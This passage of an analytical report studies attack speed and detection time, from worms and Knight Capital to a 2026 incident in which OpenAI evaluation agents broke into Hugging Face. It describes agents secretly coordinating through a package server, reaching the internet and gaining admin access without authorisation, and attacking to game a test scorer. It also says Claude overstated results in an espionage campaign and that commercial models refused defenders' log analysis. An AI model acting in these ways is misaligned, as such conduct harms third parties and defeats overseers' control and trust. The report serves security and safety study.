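Moore and colleagues' most generous assumption was that every network would take part in filtering. To relax it, they mapped the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the internet on the day Code Red struck, placed 338,652 vulnerable machines among them, and assumed that the filters took two hours to react. When three-quarters of the networks filtered their own customers' traffic, the worm still infected more than 25% of the machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept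 infections below 5% of the machines, because those providers also carry traffic between other networks.

Even the 100 best-connected providers could not hold infection below 18% against the worm that sent 100 probes a second, no matter how fast they reacted. Their filters covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm kept spreading along the rest. If the open paths were spread evenly, its doubling time would rise from 83 seconds to about two hours, still short enough for 11 doublings in a day. Partial containment slows the damage without ending the attack, so responding in one second instead of one minute can make little difference to the final loss.

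Defenders can also slow a worm before they know it exists. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how quickly each computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had this limit, a worm would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. The worm would still spread exponentially, but responders would have up to ten times as long to act.

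### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

On 1 August 2012, a stock-trading program at the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), states that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order servers. The eighth still held an old function that no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold. When 212 ordinary customer orders reached that function, it kept sending trades for each order long after the order had been filled.

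Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The average is somewhat artificial, because the final loss also depended on what the unwanted shares were worth when Knight got rid of them. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors overpaid and others got a bargain.

Detection took very little of this time. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account mixed trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. Most of T was therefore spent on recognition, decision and execution, and a better alarm at the market's opening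 would have saved little time.

An alarm before the market opened could have prevented the entire loss. From about 8:01 that morning, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the error behind the failure. Staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on these. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the first bad trade.

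Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused further customer orders to activate the old function on those servers too. The SEC order gives no minute-by-minute losses, but the damage rate probably rose after this mistake. If so, stopping the program in half the time would have prevented more than half of the loss.

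Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account's positions, but had not linked it to anything that could stop trading. By the end, the firm had unintended net positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at the limit could have reduced the loss to a tiny fraction of $460 million without anyone having to understand the fault.

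### The CrowdStrike update: 78 minutes, then days of repair

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 had a similar cause, but its harm was spread very differently over time. CrowdStrike's security software runs on computers in many large organisations and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The file crashed Windows computers that received it, but computers that first connected after the withdrawal were unaffected.

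Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. That is an average of about 109,000 devices a minute over 78 minutes. The table compares this with the other rates.

| Event | Time counted | Harm | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 14 h | almost 360,000 machines infected | 430 machines a minute |
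| Slammer, 2003 | 10 min | at least 67,500 machines infected | 6,750 machines a minute |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 min | $460 million lost | $10 million a minute |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 min | 8.5 million machines crashed | 109,000 machines a minute |

An attack's average rate can hide large changes in pace. Code Red infected 2,000 machines a minute at its peak, almost five times its average rate.

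Withdrawing the file contained the problem by preventing further crashes, but it did not restart machines that had already crashed. Staff had to repair these by hand until CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline was higher than they suggest.

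Most of the measurable harm came after the file was withdrawn. Delta Air Lines (2024) told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The file circulated for 78 minutes, about 1% of that period, between midnight and 1:30 a.m. on the US East Coast, when few flights leave. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. Nearly all of these losses must have been residual harm.

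Hospital data allow a more careful estimate. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it had data for. Of the services whose recovery it timed, 58.1% were back within six hours, 34.1% took between six and 48 hours, and 7.8% took more than 48. Suppose every service failed the moment CrowdStrike released the file, and that the fastest group recovered when CrowdStrike withdrew it, the middle group after six hours and the slowest after 48. About 80% of the downtime would then come after the withdrawal. The true share after the withdrawal must be at least that high, because these assumptions put as much of the downtime as possible before it.

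Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) uses a model to estimate the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It does not break the loss down by time. If the financial loss followed the same pattern as hospital downtime, at least $4.3 billion of it came after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the average loss per company at $143 million for airlines and $6 million for manufacturers. The total depended as much on which businesses used the crashed machines as on how many machines crashed.

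Withdrawing the file sooner could have prevented much of the loss, because each crash avoided would also have avoided the hours or days of harm that followed it. If machines crashed at a steady pace, withdrawing the file after 39 minutes would have spared about half of them and perhaps half of the loss, but if most crashed in the first ten minutes, it would have achieved very little. CrowdStrike's published reviews do not include minute-by-minute crash counts, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

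Faster repair was a separate way to reduce the loss. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers recovered more slowly than those running in the cloud. CrowdStrike's remedies included better testing and staged releases, in which a new file goes to a small group of machines first. A staged release lowers the damage rate in the first minutes, before anyone knows something is wrong.

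### The pace of AI attackers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the clearest account of an AI system working at speed in a real attack. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second.

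Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the full extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. If Anthropic had left the accounts open throughout, an agent making two requests a second could have made about 1.7 million requests in that time.

People chose the targets and directed the campaign, so it was not a rogue AI attack. It is evidence about the pace of automated attacks, but only weak evidence about the damage they do. Many requests in such a campaign do no harm in themselves, and Anthropic did not quantify the victims' losses, so we cannot convert requests per second into a value of r.

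The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much of an attack an AI agent can complete alone on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps from first entry to final goal. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each limited to 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8.

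The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish. In April 2026 it reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. These hours measure the skilled human work an agent can replace, not how long its attack would last. The simulated network also had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

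### What limits the pace

Computing power can limit what an AI agent does. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an agent that has to pay for its computing, or steal it, may not get as far. The need for computing power also makes it harder for an agent to copy itself. The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte message, which a 100-megabit connection can send in about 30 millionths of a second. Sending a 100-gigabyte AI model over the same connection would take more than two hours, and the model would then need powerful hardware to run on.

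This slows only an agent that spreads by moving its whole model. An agent could instead attack many targets from a single group of computers, or write and release an ordinary worm that spread as fast as Slammer. Shutting down the agent would not stop the worm, so the attack would continue until responders had contained both.

Errors also slow an attack. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the espionage campaign. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its work. In a rogue AI attack nobody would do that checking, and the agent would lose time on false leads unless it caught its own mistakes. But errors do not always reduce damage, as Knight's program lost $10 million a minute through errors alone.

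Waiting for the target systems to respond can also slow an attack. Code Red waited for an answer from each address before moving on, and Moore and colleagues identify this wait as the main reason it spread much more slowly than Slammer, which needed no answer. An agent that reads the result of each action before choosing the next has to wait too, as Code Red did. It can make up for some of this delay by running many copies in parallel, if it has enough computing power.

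Access may matter most. Slammer searched the whole internet and found about 75,000 machines it could infect. CrowdStrike's file reached more than 100 times as many without searching, because their owners had already agreed to accept whatever the company sent. Knight's program likewise already had permission to trade on the stock exchanges. A rogue AI that starts outside its victims' systems has to spend part of T gaining entry, and responders may catch it before it does much harm. One that already has such permissions can begin at its full damage rate, and the time responders have then depends largely on what its operator allowed it to do.

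## How long human intruders go unnoticed in computer networks

People noticed the trouble caused by the Slammer worm and Knight Capital's trading program almost at once. But intruders in a company's network usually try to hide, and their victims may take weeks or months to notice them. Security firms have measured this delay for more than a decade, so much of the evidence on how long it takes to detect a hiding attacker comes from human intrusions.

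### How investigators date a break-in

The longest series of dwell times comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Kutscher bases the 2025 figures on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations.

Investigators can usually establish the date of detection easily, because someone saw an alert or received a warning. They have to work out the date of entry from traces the intruder left in logins, files and network records. If the intruder used a stolen password, the earliest trace may be a login that looks ordinary. Mandiant describes intruders who wiped logs and disguised changes to files, and notes that devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, store little evidence and may lose it when restarted. If the earliest traces are gone, the intrusion looks shorter than it was.

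Statistics on detection time leave out intrusions that nobody discovers. In Mandiant's 2025 data, 61.6% of intrusions were discovered within 30 days, and the published median time to discovery was 14 days. If one intrusion stayed hidden for good for every four discovered, including the hidden ones would lower that share to 49% and raise the median to just over 30 days.

Mandiant's published figures also leave out firms that never call an investigator. A company whose own software stops an intruder within minutes has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the figures may overstate how long intruders generally go unnoticed. But small firms that can't afford an investigator may be slower to notice intruders than Mandiant's clients, which would make the figures too short.

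Better detection can raise the median time to detection. If several companies search their old records and find intruders who arrived three years ago, their security has improved, but the statistics for the year of discovery will include several three-year cases.

### From 416 days to 14

Mandiant's median time to detection fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose slightly. The table shows the medians in days and the share of intrusions discovered very early or very late.

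| Year | All cases | Victim noticed | Someone outside told the victim | Within a week | After more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | – | – |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 35.3% | 14.2% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 45.1% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 41.5% | 6.0% |

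Mandiant attributes the recent rise mainly to spies and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Each group had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025. In his announcement of the figures, Kutscher suggests that attackers are also getting better at evading defences.

At least part of the rise probably reflects a change in the mix of attackers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. The median for intrusions that victims noticed themselves fell by a day. A change in mix can raise the overall median even if no company has become slower at spotting the same kind of intruder. It can also lower the median, so the long decline since 2011 may overstate how much defenders have improved.

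In 2025 victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 6% in 2011. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted them to another 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, typically with a ransom note, after a median of seven days. Victims who noticed an intruder on their own took nine days, but the shorter time is not evidence of good defence, because the attackers chose when to reveal themselves.

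In ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, intruders went unnoticed for a median of nine days. The median was five days when the attackers revealed the intrusion themselves, as they did in 44% of cases, and 12 days when victims discovered it. The gap likely arises because faster attackers tend to send a ransom note before the victim notices them, so victims mostly discover the slower attacks.

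Detection times also varied very widely around the overall median of 14 days. In 2025, 26.7% of intrusions went unnoticed for one to six months and 11.6% for longer, including a few for five years or more. Even if every intrusion had lasted only the minimum for its duration range, the mean would be 45 days, more than three times the median.

The 11.6% of intrusions that lasted more than six months must account for at least 38% of all the days that intruders spent unnoticed. If intrusions typically fall in the middle of their duration bands, the share is about 70%. If damage accrues at a constant rate, expected damage depends on the mean duration, so these few long intrusions could easily do more harm than all the others together.

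### Minutes to spread, weeks to notice

Intruders spread much faster than victims notice them. Mandiant's median dwell time is about 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. The two firms investigated different cases, but that can't explain such a large gap. By the time a typical victim learns of a break-in, the intruder has probably moved well beyond the first machine.

Criminals have also become much faster at passing access to one another. Some groups specialise in breaking in, often with malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and leave the ransomware to others. The median time before a second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Mandiant, many of the first groups now work directly with a partner instead of selling access on underground markets, and install the partner's software during the break-in.

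The 22 seconds measure how soon the second group can get in. It may wait much longer to act, and Mandiant notes that such groups can use the access when they choose. But defenders have lost several hours in which they could have removed a minor infection before more dangerous criminals gained access. Alerts about such infections often get low priority, even though in 30% of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in through an earlier break-in by another group. That was twice the share in 2024.

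Kutscher estimates that attackers begin exploiting a software flaw, on average, seven days before its maker releases a fix. Even a company that installs every fix on the day it appears can therefore be too late, and then has to rely on detecting the intruder.

### Whether slow responses make breaches expensive

Breaches that take longer to detect and contain cost more in IBM's surveys, as we would expect if time drives damage. The latest survey, which the Ponemon Institute carried out with IBM's sponsorship, covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Breaches that took less than 200 days cost $4.32 million, against $5.65 million for longer ones. The gap was similar in the previous edition, at $3.87 million against $5.01 million.

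IBM presents faster detection as a cause of lower breach costs. Troy Bettencourt, the head of its X-Force security unit, told CyberScoop in 2025 that faster detection was among the most effective ways to reduce the cost of breaches. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article by the US law firm Baker Donelson, more cautiously calls the link a strong correlation. It also suggests that response times rose in 2026 because complex attacks take longer to investigate and repair. But that complexity could also raise costs directly.

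Even if time explained the entire cost gap, cost would have risen less than proportionally with time. Each group must contain about half of the breaches for their costs to average out to the overall mean of $4.99 million. The shorter breaches averaged less than 200 days, so the longer ones must have averaged at least 293 days to give the overall mean of 247 days. The longer breaches therefore lasted at least 47% longer but cost 31% more. If the shorter breaches averaged 100 days, the longer ones averaged about 390, nearly four times as long for the same 31% increase in cost. With a constant damage rate and no residual harm, cost would have risen in proportion to time.

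Comparing different kinds of breach seems to show a much stronger effect. The figures in the table come from IBM's 2025 survey.

| How the breach began | Days to identify and contain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's systems compromised | 267 | $4.91 million |
| Malicious insider | 260 | $4.92 million |
| Phishing | 254 | $4.80 million |
| Stolen login details | 246 | $4.67 million |
| Software flaw exploited | 245 | $4.24 million |
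| Denial-of-service attack | 236 | $4.41 million |
| System error | 216 | $3.61 million |
| Physical theft or security problem | 214 | $4.07 million |
| Employee's mistake | 213 | $3.62 million |

Across these nine averages, the correlation between time and cost is 0.93, and a straight line fitted to them rises by about $23,000 for each extra day. Breaches through a supplier took 25% longer than those due to an employee's mistake and cost 36% more. Cost therefore rose faster than time, although the comparison of short and long breaches implies that it rises more slowly. This is probably because the kind of breach also affects cost directly. Someone who breaks in through a supplier is probably looking for something valuable, unlike an employee who sends a file to the wrong address.

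Across the nine editions of IBM's breach report from 2018 to 2026, the average cost of a breach tended to be higher when the mean time to identify and contain one was shorter, with a correlation of about −0.6. Between the 2021 and 2024 editions, for example, the mean time fell from 287 to 258 days while the average cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. Other influences on cost therefore outweighed changes in response time of this size. The correlation doesn't show that slow responses save money, since prices rose over the period and the surveyed organisations changed.

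For example, between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the mean time rose by six days and the average cost by $550,000. Even at $23,000 a day, six more days would add only $138,000, about a quarter of that increase.

Part of the correlation comes from the way IBM calculates cost. In 2025, $1.47 million of the average breach cost, about a third, went on what IBM calls detection and escalation, which includes investigation, audits, crisis management and reports to the board. A breach that is hard to investigate therefore tends to be long and expensive, even if the attacker did nothing after the first day. Removing the attacker sooner saves this money only if the investigation also ends sooner.

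Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security dealt with breaches 80 days faster in 2025 and spent $1.9 million less on each. Speed could account for about half of that saving, if all the costs of detection, escalation and lost business build up evenly over the life of a breach. Those costs came to $2.85 million over 241 days, or about $11,800 a day, so 80 fewer days would save about $950,000. Much of the rest may arise because companies that invest heavily in security also protect their data better and have less to lose in a breach.

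IBM's survey covers only organisations that knew about their breach and agreed to discuss it. The breaches in the 2025 edition involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records each, so small breaches and the very largest are missing. If a fast response often keeps a breach below that range, IBM's figures could understate the benefit of speed.

A stronger test would follow individual breaches and compare those of similar size and type. Ideally, it would also use an outside event that sped up detection for only some victims, such as a police raid that uncovered a list of hacked companies. Companies on the list would learn of their intruders early for reasons unrelated to their own security, so any difference in later costs would be better evidence of how detection time affects those costs.

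### SolarWinds: a long intrusion with uneven harm

The intrusion at SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, went unnoticed for far longer than most. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, were in the company's systems by September 2019. They hid a backdoor, a secret way in, in updates that SolarWinds sent to customers from March 2020. The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months and could have been inside some customers' networks for nearly nine months.

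SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly 0.6% of the 18,000. For most of the others, the main known consequence was having to check whether anyone had used the backdoor. Many of them had it on their systems for months, so serious harm depended mainly on whom the intruders chose to pursue and little on dwell time.

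The number of exposed customers grew more slowly after June 2020, when the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' production system and new updates no longer contained the backdoor. Detection in September instead of December would have left almost as many customers needing to check their systems, though it could have spared the agencies three months of spying. Detection in the first six months, before March 2020, would have protected every customer, although the attack did little visible harm in that period.

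A more recent campaign shows a similar limit of detection. Kutscher describes criminals who broke into companies' Oracle business software in August 2025 and sent extortion e-mails in September, claiming to have stolen documents. If the documents had already been taken, noticing the intruders a week before the e-mails arrived would not have reversed the theft.

### What carries over to an AI attacker

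None of these statistics describes rogue AI attacks. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. IBM classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, but by this it mostly means that people used AI tools. According to Baker Donelson, nearly half of these attacks involved deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice.

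IBM puts the average cost of AI-enabled breaches at $6 million, about $1 million more than the overall average. Some of that difference isn't due to AI, because the overall average also includes accidents, which cost less.

The methods human intruders use to hide would also work for an AI agent. Many intruders use stolen passwords and the victim's own administrative tools, so their actions resemble normal work. They also favour machines that cannot run standard monitoring software. An agent that misuses permissions its operator gave it would have less need for stolen passwords. The closest human parallel is North Korean IT workers, who have genuine accounts because their employers hired them and who go unnoticed for a median of four months.

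But those workers have good reason to avoid attention, since they are paid only as long as nobody notices. A rogue agent might have no such reason. It may be noticed within hours if it deletes records because it misread its task, as in the logistics firm example, though an agent that quietly copies data could stay hidden as long as a spy. The 122-day median is therefore a plausible guide only for agents that hide or whose actions look harmless.

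Investigators may find it easier to establish when an attack began if the attacker is an AI agent rather than a person. An operator can record every instruction an agent receives and every command it runs, and keep those records where the agent can't change them. Human intruders leave no comparable record, so investigators depend on whatever the victims' systems recorded. They would have only that evidence for an AI agent too, once it moved to computers its operator doesn't control.

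Speed is the hardest difference to account for when applying data on human intruders to AI agents. In a 14-day intrusion, an agent working around the clock has 336 hours, while a person working eight hours a day has 112, and the agent may do much more in each hour. The extra speed may add little within a single network, since even a human expert would need only about 14 hours to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. An agent would have a greater advantage if it used the time to attack many networks at once.

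Mandiant's figures are also too coarse for studying attacks at machine speed. The shortest band in its distribution covers a week and contains 41.5% of the cases from 2025. A victim that noticed an intruder after ten minutes falls in the same band as one that took six days. Against an attack that doubles every hour, a response after ten minutes would prevent nearly all the damage, while a response after six days would prevent almost none.

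## How long it took to notice and stop AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a rogue AI attack, because nobody had told the agents to do it and OpenAI did not know they were doing it. The incident gives more direct evidence of how long a rogue AI agent might go unnoticed than break-ins by people do.

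In the July attack, Hugging Face, the victim, shut the agents out less than two and a half days after they first extracted secrets from its machines. OpenAI, the operator, did not notice the attack until more than eight days after that first extraction, and then only because agents were also attacking its own network.

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and all are in UTC. Hugging Face released its own timeline on 27 July, and the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

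### Early signs at OpenAI, May to July

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new research models on tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could fetch software from an internal package server. On 12 May an agent left a note on this server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began using the server to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

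An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board around 26 May, almost as soon as this began, and also saw some forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package server, and the next day a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They found agents using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

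The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed the server late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders this time found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and they took the server offline the same day. They had rebuilt the server and had it running by 01:16 on 6 July, and the rebuild erased the agents' messages.

The agents first reached the internet without permission 40 days before responders took the server offline, and had held administrator access for nine days by then. A team noticed the activity at about the time it started, so very little of the delay was in detection. For nearly all of the 40 days, people knew something was wrong but either did not understand it or did not think it serious enough to stop.

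The fix lasted about two days. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. Agents had a new message board by that afternoon. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, and that the agents rebuilt the board through a completely different mechanism.

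The attack started again even though OpenAI had cleared the server of the agents' accounts, their messages and the flaw they were known to have used. OpenAI was still running the same research model, which had gone through training while the first message board and the internet access were available. It later found that during one of its training runs, agents probed the systems around them more and more often because doing so sometimes earned them a reward.

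Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, because the attack came from new runs that OpenAI started in July. It might have helped if it had led someone to ask why the agents were behaving this way. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### From a message board to several clusters

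OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what these agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

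Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and the number had doubled about every half hour. It took another three hours to reach 76. Growth picked up again when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which found and joined the board. OpenAI was unknowingly supplying the attack with new agents, which did not spread by copying themselves as a worm does. It could have cut off the supply at any time.

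The agents' first outside target was a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. They took control of it on 9 July and used it as a base. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board.

The agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. OpenAI says they went from running code on a single worker, a small unit of Hugging Face's data-processing system, to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one system) in under 13 hours.

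Hugging Face's timeline implies an even faster takeover. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July, just over six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI's longer figure probably runs until early on 12 July, when agents showed that they could change things in the clusters as well as view them.

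Hugging Face had 18 to 24 hours after the first secrets were stolen to prevent the takeover, all on a Saturday and in the early hours of Sunday.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of 163 an hour. Almost 44% of the actions fell on 11 July, when the average was 320 an hour. These figures don't measure the rate of damage. On 10 July the agents carried out only 1,135 actions, but they found, among other things, the set of credentials that gave them a way into Hugging Face.

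### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in its security alerts, and a combination of signals it picked out revealed the break-in. This suggests that AI can help defenders against an AI attacker, but here it did not work fast enough to keep the agents out of the clusters.

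According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts did not receive a high enough priority. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the warnings late. Among the improvements it listed afterwards, Hugging Face said that a serious alert would now reach a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". This implies that such alerts could previously take longer, perhaps especially at weekends.

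Hugging Face has not given the hour when it detected the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had done so "earlier this week", and it had cut off the agents' access by 14:14 on Monday. If its week began on Monday, it detected the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the first secrets were stolen, and cut off access at most about 14 hours after that.

The split is uncertain, because a company may not word its first announcement that carefully. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. So the defenders and agents probably went back and forth before the final lockout, and the defenders may have noticed the agents well before then.

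The total time, T, is much more certain. It was at most 57 hours and 36 minutes from the first theft of secrets to the last recorded action. Counting from 10 July, when agents tested the leaked credentials, it would be about 77 hours.

Three days after containing the intrusion, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. The company also had no way to switch the agents off, and they were still active elsewhere for another week.

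### The analysis that commercial models refused

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial AI models to analyze the log of more than 17,000 actions, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to noze, these models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

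The refusals probably did not lengthen T by much, because Hugging Face was already acting to stop the intrusion when it retrieved the attackers' logs from the base on Modal. Slow analysis matters more afterwards. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so anyone relying on it could have left the rest in use for the agents to try again.

The refusals could do more harm in another attack. If defenders needed the analysis to know which machines to disconnect, each hour spent looking for a model that would perform it would add an hour to T. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready before an incident.

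### Why the intrusion ended on 13 July

The attack had already lost much of its force before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why. They think an outside process ended the runs unexpectedly, partly because they saw no agents discussing a moment when many of them would run out of budget together.

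The pace accordingly fell from 320 actions an hour on 11 July to 162 on 12 July and 79 during the morning and early afternoon of 13 July.

The remaining agents still did serious harm. On the afternoon of 12 July they collected production database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services, and shortly before 01:00 on 13 July they downloaded private source code. A lockout at noon on 12 July would have prevented both, although more than two-thirds of the recorded actions had already happened. The number of actions per hour is therefore a poor guide to how much harm another hour of delay will allow.

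The agents also did not stop because they had succeeded. Many had ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They quickly worked out the required answers without solving the tasks, but believed that the automated scorer would check their method and fail them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had thought they were trying to steal the solutions.

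The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained an answer, so they could have submitted the answers they had on the first day. OpenAI writes in one passage of its technical report that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. That fits the theft of some test files, but OpenAI also says the whole effort did not improve their scores.

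The sudden end of many runs slowed the intrusion, and Hugging Face ended it by locking the agents out. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen keys no longer worked. One assumed the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

### Why the damage stayed small

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software packages it publishes were clean.

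The response was too slow to explain this. The agents had administrator-level access to several clusters for 33 to 40 hours before the lockout. By comparison, the NotPetya malware brought down a bank's network in 45 seconds. An attacker trying to destroy systems could have done most of the damage long before Monday.

The damage was limited mostly because the agents wanted information about a test, and deleting customers' models would not have helped them get it. Respect for the rules did not restrain them. Their recorded reasoning includes remarks that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in.

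The agents' aim could also have led to much worse damage. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the ones running the test, which would have let the agents replace the test's target programs with easier ones. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and they found none. A connection would have given the agents a reason to alter Hugging Face's systems as well as read them.

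The list of harms may be incomplete. The logs under review showed no bulk extraction, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not prove nothing left the network. Afterward, Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines and replace many passwords and keys, and OpenAI delayed training runs of its most advanced models.

### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI read about the intrusion before it knew it was responsible. The day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

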